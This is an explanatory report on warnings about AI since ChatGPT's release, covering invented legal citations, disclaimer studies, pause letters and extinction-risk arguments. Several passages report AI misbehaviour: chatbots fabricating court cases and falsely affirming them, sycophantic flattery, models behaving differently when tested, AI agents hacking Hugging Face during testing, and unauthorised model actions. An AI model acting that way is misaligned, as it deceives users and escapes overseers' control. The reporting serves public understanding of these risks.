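# Public and Industry Warnings about AI since the Release of ChatGPT

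## What was released, and who began to warn

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. It became part of ordinary life after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI, a San Francisco company, put a free chatbot called ChatGPT on the web. In the four years since, scientists, campaigners, public officials and the AI companies themselves have warned that people are handling this technology carelessly. They mean different things by this and want different remedies. Some worry about students and lawyers copying false answers, while others think the technology could kill everyone.

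### ChatGPT and its growth

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words and phrases tend to occur together. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) draws on a UNESCO guide to explain how such a model writes. When a user types a request, known as a prompt, the model estimates how probable various next words are, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure does not check whether the resulting sentence is true.

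OpenAI then trained the model to hold a conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored answers as a trainer might, then adjusted the chatbot to earn high scores. The post that launched ChatGPT described this process and admitted that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (OpenAI, 2022). The company gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. The scoring stage had no source of truth. A model trained to be more cautious refused questions it could have answered correctly. And copying human answers was a flawed method, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, but trainers wrote from their own knowledge.

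The first warning about ChatGPT came from its maker, OpenAI, on the day of release. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a stronger one. He wrote on Twitter that the chatbot was good enough at some things "to create a misleading impression of greatness" and that "it's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now." VentureBeat interpreted the post as a response to a week and a half of hype and criticism.

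Little of the underlying technology was new. The model behind ChatGPT belonged to a series that had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI's staff expected little of it. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn but changed course in November after its alternatives failed to catch on.

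ChatGPT was new in that anybody could try it. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* that AI had been an abstraction for most people. Now they could type a question and judge the answer for themselves. OpenAI had already offered the public an image generator, DALL·E, which caused much less talk. The paper suggests this was because more jobs depend on writing than on making pictures, and because readers find machine-written text harder to recognise than machine-made images. It also credits OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which built the technology into widely used products, but that can explain only the later attention, since the first rush of users came before those products did.

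ChatGPT gained users very quickly. On 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, Altman announced that it had reached one million users. *ChatGPT In the News*, which Gernsbacher compiled for a psychology course, reproduces his post. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years.

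OpenAI's later figures count weekly rather than monthly users, which is a stricter measure. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* reports 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 800 million that October. In July 2026 the company announced a billion active users, but that total included other products, such as the programming tool Codex, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December 2026 ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

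Most of the people who first discussed ChatGPT in public liked it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues examined 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users posted between the launch and 1 February 2023. Users whose work requires programming or mathematics joined the discussion early and tended to approve, while people who write for a living joined later and had more doubts. The discussion grew more critical over those two months, mainly because sceptics joined it rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Technologists, journalists and academics are overrepresented on Twitter, so these users do not represent the general public, but the pattern suggests that much of the early doubt came from people who saw their own work at risk.

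### Warnings before 2022

Scientists had been warning about AI for years by then. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, calling for research into keeping AI safe and useful. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," the signatories wrote. They included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the three founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

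The Future of Life Institute coordinated the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) at a conference at Asilomar in California. The principles included calls for developers to cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" and for strict controls on any AI that could improve itself. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed them.

Few people outside the field took much notice. The 2015 signatories had asked for research, which required nothing of the public, and other prominent scientists dismissed the graver fears. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called a world enslaved or destroyed by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars"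 in a talk (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). The press often presented this as the view of the whole profession. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex) collects articles assuring readers that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried, although some of the best known had just signed the letter.

Ng also gave a serious reason. "AI today is still very limited," he wrote in an answer on Quora, a question-and-answer website. At the time, people's everyday experience with automated systems such as telephone menus supported this, but it became much harder to believe after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

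### Three kinds of carelessness

Careless use means relying on an AI tool's output, or giving it private data, without proper checks. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, members pasted in answers from ChatGPT that looked right but were often wrong. The site banned these answers. It "had enough of ChatGPT's nonsense within days", according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Members themselves could have prevented this by testing the code before posting it.

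Careless release means putting a model on the market before anyone has tested and reduced its dangers. Murray (2023) recalls that in February 2023 a new Microsoft chatbot told a technology journalist to leave his wife, writing, "You're married, but you love me." Checking by the journalist would not have helped. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, a precaution it could have taken before the launch.

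In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model than the one behind ChatGPT. Critics saw it as an example of careless development, in which models become more capable faster than anyone learns to control them. Three months earlier, OpenAI had conceded that it did not know how to stop ChatGPT from stating falsehoods, and VentureBeat thought the company was clearly already using the public's experiments with the chatbot to prepare its successor. Within days of GPT-4's release, campaigners and scientists drew up an open letter about a "race" to build systems that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". OpenAI considered its approach prudent, saying that each release taught it lessons that made the next, more capable system safer.

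One of these complaints can apply when the others do not. If a company trains a very powerful model but does not release it, the public cannot misuse it. People who fear careless development would still call the model dangerous, and neither better-informed users nor stricter product testing would satisfy them.

### Terms the debate depends on

In this debate, an *AI company* is one that builds *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of them keep their best models on their own computers and sell access. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers set during training. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

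*Present harms* are damage AI already does, such as false information, discrimination, fraud and lost work. *Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. Altman described an outcome on that scale in January 2023 when he said that, if AI goes badly, "it's lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in *Fortune*. The two differ in the kind of evidence available. Courts can examine fraud and economists can count lost jobs, but there is no record of AI causing an extinction, so estimates of that risk rest on argument and on inferences from smaller failures.

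Much of that argument concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and *alignment*, which is making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. ChatGPT's training shows on a small scale why alignment takes more than clear instructions. The trainers who ranked answers tended to prefer longer ones because these looked more comprehensive, and OpenAI reported that the chatbot became "excessively verbose". The rankings had rewarded a trait that nobody wanted. In 2022 this only made some answers tedious to read, but people who fear extinction expect the same gap between what training rewards and what people want in systems too capable for anyone to correct. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn, adds to their worry because it would leave less time to notice the gap.

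The proposed remedies include a *pause*, which is a temporary stop to the training of more capable models, and *pacing*, which is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Another is regulation, which risks *regulatory capture*, where rules come to serve the companies they ought to restrain. An expensive licence, for instance, may burden OpenAI very little but keep a start-up out of the market.

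### Fifteen warnings, 2022–2026

| Date | Who spoke | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | That nobody rely on ChatGPT for anything important yet |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, with Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two fellow researchers, in reply | Rules that make companies open about their systems and answerable for harm done now |
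| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, on leaving Google | No further scaling up until researchers know whether they can control the result |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, before the US Senate | A federal agency to license the most capable models |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, with hundreds of scientists and executives | That the world give extinction risk from AI the priority it gives pandemics and nuclear war |
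| October 2023 | Encode Justice, a youth campaign, and the Future of Life Institute | Three US policies, licensing among them, against current and future harms |
| December 2023 | John Roberts, Chief Justice of the United States | Caution and humility in any use of AI in legal work |
| February 2024 | The Elders, a group of former world leaders, and the Future of Life Institute | Urgent action on ungoverned AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons |
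| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies | Freedom to voice safety concerns without retaliation |
| Autumn 2025 | Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| March 2026 | The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration | AI that supports people instead of replacing them |
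| September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A law against superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development |
| November 2026 | António Guterres, UN Secretary-General | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year |
| November 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | A slower pace at the frontier, starting with a delay to Anthropic's own next model |

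The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 letter, published five of these fifteen appeals. Its pause letter drew the most attention early on; Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the news broke. By late 2026 the speakers held higher office. *Reason* magazine described the Sanders and Casar bill that November, Al Jazeera reported Guterres's call, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the five months between his two entries, Altman went from giving advice about one product to asking the government to license a whole class of them.

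These appeals and the replies to them contain five views. Some people think careless use is the main danger, and that users can avoid most of the harm by checking AI output. Others think development must stop or slow. The leading companies have mostly argued for building the technology under rules. Some critics reply that the warnings mislead people about what AI can do and who is responsible for it, and others think the warnings are themselves harmful.

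## The case that careless use is the main danger

People who see careless use as the main danger argue that a chatbot's false answer harms nobody until somebody acts on it. Someone about to file a court document or take a pill knows what is at stake and can often check the answer first, while the company that built the chatbot cannot know what each user will do with it. Lawyers and doctors were responsible for checking their work long before AI could help with it, so society needs no new agency or treaty to hold them to that duty. The view also covers deliberate misuse, such as criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, but most of its advice is for people who mean no harm and trust AI too much.

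Many institutions have written this view into their rules. In July 2024 the American Bar Association told lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 that their existing duties of competence and confidentiality apply when they use generative AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new American court rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that Berkeley's law school now bars AI from most coursework. OpenAI asks customers in its terms of use not to treat the output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice.

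### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example of careless use comes from a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck and injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years to sue, and Mata had taken almost two and a half.

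Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing it. He had about thirty years' experience, all in state courts, and his firm's research database gave little access to federal cases. According to P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and family members and took it for "a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and when he then asked for supporting cases, and for more after that, the chatbot "complied by making them up".

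Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the precedents. Neither man withdrew the filing. When Castel ordered them to produce the decisions, LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. On 25 April he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

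The excerpts contained errors that a careful reader would notice. One supposed decision, "Varghese", began as a claim over a man's death and turned into another man's complaint about missing a flight to New York. Another cited itself as a precedent. Schwartz had searched for "Varghese" and failed to find it, but he did not tell the court. He did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May. On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Castel (2023) also dismissed the injury claim because Mata had sued too late.

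Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for failing to check the cases and for making false statements afterwards, and he wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had confessed in March or April. His account strongly supports the view that users are responsible, because either lawyer could have prevented the harm by looking up the cases, and they had several chances to do so.

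When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, the answer was that it "does indeed exist" and that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the leading legal databases, carried it. Schwartz gave shifting accounts of when and why he asked, and Castel did not find them credible. But a more innocent user could easily mistake such an answer for verification, so the exchange fits less well with the view that careless use is the main danger.

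### The count of invented citations

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suspected in 2023 that the publicity would protect many other lawyers from similar mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called this assumption naive. The mistakes had continued by then, and Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had begun collecting rulings on filings that contain "hallucinations", or material invented by an AI model. Charlotin includes a ruling if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and adds a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

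The list has grown quickly. It had 712 rulings at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Charlotin had found 1,398 by early May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

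New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, but part of it may only reflect the time rulings take to reach him. His total is about 230 higher than the sum of the 712 cases known at the end of 2025 and the 1,390 from 2026, presumably because he kept finding older ones. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way. Lawyers are unlikely to have been using AI less. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the students who work at law firms between terms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

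Most of the people on the list represented themselves, often because they could not get a lawyer, and they may not know how to look up a precedent. But the list also includes people whose job is to catch such errors. In spring 2026, Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order after a prosecutor and a judge had both failed to catch invented cases, and a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

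Charlotin does not find the total alarming. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. His view weakens the case that careless use is the main danger, since invented citations are its best-documented form. But courts are unusually good at exposing mistakes, because every filing has an opponent with a reason to look for them, and most other documents have no such reader. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) described many such errors even in a large consulting firm's report on AI. Nobody counts the errors in ordinary business reports, school essays or medical advice, so the court figures cannot show how much harm careless use does overall.

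### What companies told users and staff

Companies' advice to the public has changed little since 2022. When Altman posted that people should not rely on ChatGPT for anything important, he called it great for "fun creative inspiration" but "not such a good idea" for factual questions, VentureBeat reported. In November 2025, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai made nearly the same distinction. He called AI helpful "if you want to creatively write something" but "prone to some errors", and told people not to "blindly trust" it, according to BBC's *Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*. Google also displays a notice on its AI tools, according to Entrepreneur's *Google CEO Warns Against 'Blindly Trusting' Whatever AI Says*. A common version reads "AI responses may include mistakes".

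In the interview, Pichai recommended Google Search as a more reliable alternative to AI. But six months earlier, Google had begun building its Gemini chatbot into Search, which people use mainly to look up facts.

Employers worried more about what staff typed into chatbots than about what the chatbots produced. In May 2023 Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools from company devices after engineers uploaded confidential code to ChatGPT. Samsung feared that it could not retrieve or delete data on another company's computers. A month later Reuters reported that Alphabet had told its employees not to enter confidential material into chatbots, including its own Bard, which it was then promoting worldwide. Alphabet also advised engineers not to directly use code written by chatbots. Alphabet knew as much about these systems as any company, so its caution is good evidence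 that the risk was real.

The same risk applies to private users. In 2026 a federal court in New York held that a person's conversations with a chatbot are not protected by privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyers and clients secret, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Somebody who describes a legal problem to a chatbot may therefore be creating evidence that the other side can use.

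Companies have also warned their investors. In October 2025 the Conference Board, a business research group, reported that 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index had described a material AI risk in their annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. They mentioned damage to reputation most often. These disclosures show how far concern has spread among corporate lawyers, but they are weak evidence of actual danger, because investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk, and listing one that never materialises does it little harm.

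### Emotional reliance and minors

Warnings about relying on chatbots for comfort and personal advice came later. In August 2025 Altman wrote about the addictive side of ChatGPT and about people who let it guide their important decisions. The prospect made him "uneasy", according to Salon's *OpenAI's Altman admits the way people might use ChatGPT makes him "uneasy"* (2025). Unlike a legal citation, a chatbot's advice on whether to leave a marriage cannot be checked in a library.

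The argument from careless use is even harder to apply to children, because it assumes that users are adults who can judge the risk. American officials have therefore addressed the companies instead of the users. In August 2025, after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, wrote to about a dozen AI companies. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," they warned. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on young people. In December, 42 attorneys general sent a second letter about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions, and asked for safety tests before release and outside audits.

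In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite bills in California and New York, aimed especially at protecting minors, that are based on the assumption that on-screen warnings can help users resist a chatbot's influence.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this assumption on 2,610 adults. Each participant described a real conflict with another person to a chatbot and discussed it over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the participant's conduct as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that such flattery, known as sycophancy, makes people less willing to repair their relationships. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human. The third group's banner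 added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two longer labels made people more wary. Participants who saw one of them rated the chatbot's moral trustworthiness 0.18 or 0.16 standard deviations lower, depending on the label, than those who saw no label (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). These differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Participants who saw the longer labels also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again.

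Yet it influenced them almost as much as before. With the labels, people's belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and their willingness to apologise or make amends hardly changed.

The result does not prove that labels are useless. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having, and the margins of error for people's belief that they were right extend to about 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. But for willingness to make amends, the margins on the longest label rule out a benefit of 0.15. The experiment measured what people intended after one conversation, not what they later did, and it concerned flattery rather than false facts.

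Other evidence suggests that warnings work better when they are specific. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which labels from fact-checkers made people less likely to believe and share false content. Those labels identify particular items as false, whereas the notice under a chatbot's answers is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so readers can't use it to tell which answers are wrong.

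A much smaller study by a high-school student, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), tested the kind of disclaimer that most chatbots carry. It showed 52 people short passages of advice on money, health and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, at the top or not at all. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was bold and 3.12 when there was none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The question seems to have measured very little, since people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer they had not seen. One participant said that a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. A single remark cannot establish this effect, but it is worth testing on a larger scale.

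Warnings have been disappearing from AI models' answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions taken from common internet searches, asking each question three times. It counted a disclaimer only if the model said explicitly that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

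| Year of the models' release | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The team also gave the models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The disclaimer rate for these images fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for those of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers for either questions or images. Google's models kept more of them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached one to 68.8% of its answers about X-rays. Across all years, the models attached disclaimers to only 2.5% of their answers about the safety of medicines, where a mistake can do immediate harm.

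The exact size of the decline is less certain than it appears from the figures, because only one model represents 2022 and the mix of companies changed from year to year. Sharma and colleagues also reached the models through the interface for software developers, so they would have missed any notice that a company prints beside the chat window. The decline within OpenAI's series is harder to dismiss. For mammograms, the rate across successive versions of GPT-4o fell from 11.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

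The researchers could not tell why this happened, but they found that models that read the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous because even an accurate model does not replace a doctor, though one could argue that a more reliable tool needs fewer warnings. They want a disclaimer on every medical answer, worded according to how serious the case is. The labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested give some reason to doubt that this would change what patients do, though neither study measured whether a medical disclaimer leads more people to see a doctor.

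### Who should do the checking

Critics say telling users to be careful shifts the blame from the company that made the product to the person who trusted it. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, made this complaint about Pichai's interview. In BOOM's *Sundar Pichai Warns*, she says AI systems "make up answers to please us" and urges Google to take more responsibility for accuracy instead of leaving it to users. According to Search Engine Journal, the interviewer had made a similar point to Pichai, saying Google had "a special responsibility" because its own researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT.

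Users have also had little help learning what to be careful about. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about chatbots and health from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Their tone was generally positive and became more so. Few of them explained that chatbots generate new text instead of retrieving facts, a distinction Schwartz had not understood.

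Defenders of the view can answer that a lawyer still owes the court an honest filing, even if a company may owe its customers a better product. If lawyers could blame the software, people who never chose to use it would bear the harm from the lawyers' mistakes. Castel listed some of these people: the opponent who spends money exposing the fake cases, the client who loses real arguments, and the judges whose names appear on invented opinions. Better tools do not remove the lawyer's duty. Some legal research products retrieve real documents and write their answers from them, but UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which such products still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

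This reply is convincing for professionals, who are trained and paid to check. It is much weaker for most of the people on Charlotin's list, who had no lawyer, and it hardly applies to children. A safer product is likely to help both of these groups more than another warning. Making companies liable for defective products, as some critics propose in place of licensing, would give them a reason to build safer ones.

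The recent fall in invented citations also favours the critics, if Charlotin is right that better models caused it. The number of cases multiplied during three years of fines, headlines and reminders to lawyers, then began to fall when the models improved. But users will still have to check, because better models make different mistakes. Hicks warns of AI-written arguments that "quietly hurt the client". Every case cited in such a filing may be real, so looking up the citations will not reveal the problem, and only someone who understands the client's position can find it.

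## The case for stopping or slowing AI development

Checking an AI system's work protects people only if they can recognise its mistakes and undo the damage. Campaigners who want to stop or slow AI development expect companies to build systems so capable that people can do neither. Their case has four steps:

1. AI capabilities are growing fast, and the companies are trying to speed up the growth.
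2. Nobody knows how to reliably control a system much more capable than people.
3. Competition prevents any one company from stopping for long by itself.
4. Governments must therefore stop or slow all the companies together, by law or by an agreement they can enforce.

### The argument and the objections to it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) said that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". By September 2026 OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told them it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than any it had released. AI companies also hope to reach recursive self-improvement. *Why I left Anthropic’s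 safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) warns that if they succeed, progress may go "from merely fast to uncontrollable".

Sceptics object that past growth may not continue and that talk of superintelligence is hype. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that its staff might be wrong but said they knew of no natural law that would halt progress. If progress stalls by itself, a limit set above today's models will do very little harm, because nobody will reach it. The sceptics' position has weakened since 2023, although a breakthrough in mathematics does not prove that superintelligence is near.

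The worry about control starts with how companies make these systems. They train a model instead of writing its rules, so they can see what goes in and what comes out but understand little of what happens in between. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had developed goals of its own. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." The paper also describes how a system told to maximise its score in a racing game may drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. A programmer can correct such a system, but might not be able to correct a superintelligence.

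Company executives reply that more powerful models mostly follow their users' intentions better, though Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when such a model does not. Evidence of good behaviour is also less reliable than it looks, because models may behave differently when they think nobody is testing them. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that models "know when they're being tested". In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its models. The attack is strong evidence that developers cannot reliably contain the systems they already have. No incident so far can show whether a more capable system would kill everyone.

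Many advocates claim only that the odds of disaster are too high to accept. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The answers must therefore depend partly on wording. James Koppel, a programmer who signed the 2023 letter, thinks that even a 1% chance would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. On this view, good grounds for thinking that the chance is not negligible are enough, even without an exact figure.

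Anthropic's conduct supports the claim that no company can stop alone. In February 2026 it removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), it argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. Companies do sometimes stop. OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, and Nolan reports that Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its models. But OpenAI began training its more powerful model in the same month. A company can apparently stop for weeks, but learning to control superintelligence could take years.

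Exaggerated fears may also account for some of the pressure. Coxon told Axios that people who wanted to push ahead sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If those fears are exaggerated, companies might slow down once they could verify that their rivals were slowing too.

Companies would still need help from governments because, as Benton points out, agreeing among themselves to hold back could break competition law. The usual objection to government action is that other countries would catch up. The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building something uncontrollable. The point about time doesn't apply to a stop lasting years, which would need China's participation and some way to check that every country was complying. Benton is optimistic that engineers can build the technical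 means to manage the pace of progress, and thinks political will is the harder part.

### The pause letter of March 2023

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Companies could keep selling existing products, and most AI research could continue.

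The signatories wanted the companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance, so that new systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. To support the request, they cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point was "now".

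The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a threshold only a few companies were able to cross. The institute suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it, but did not specify an amount. Any fixed amount would have become less useful as developers learned to get more from the same computation. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was true, the pause might have interrupted little at OpenAI, whose work had caused the alarm.

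The institute acknowledged that the rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months, but hoped that a short break would let competing companies coordinate and help build political support. Its precedent was the decision by scientists in the 1970s to halt experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules for resuming the work. Unlike AI companies, those scientists were not competing to sell a product used by millions of people.

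The institute consulted Russell and Bengio while drafting the letter, and both signed it. Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and three researchers at DeepMind also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Somebody leaked the letter before the institute was ready, and the institute had to remove false names that people had added to the list. By 5 May it counted 27,565 signatures, but the companies did not pause.

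### What the signatories expected

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, to ask why they had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not share the fears of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who signed, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory admitted not having read the whole letter.

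The signatories interviewed had signed the letter because they thought a public warning would be useful. Some wanted to push regulators to act. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since an executive who wanted to slow down could now point to outside pressure. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Many were more concerned about false information, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies than about extinction, but all thought development was moving too fast.

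The sample is small, and people who cared most about the letter were probably more likely to reply. Even so, the interviews are a good reason not to treat the signatures as a count of experts who feared extinction. The letter also shouldn't be judged only by its failure to bring about a pause, because most of these signatories were trying to get attention and succeeded.

### Hinton, Yudkowsky and the campaigns

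Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had believed that AI with general, human-like abilities was decades away, but now expected it sooner, as Lichtenberg recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Hinton has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. His warning was hard to dismiss as ignorance because his research had helped create the technology. But expertise in neural networks does not make someone a reliable forecaster, and his change of mind shows how much even the best-informed estimates can change.

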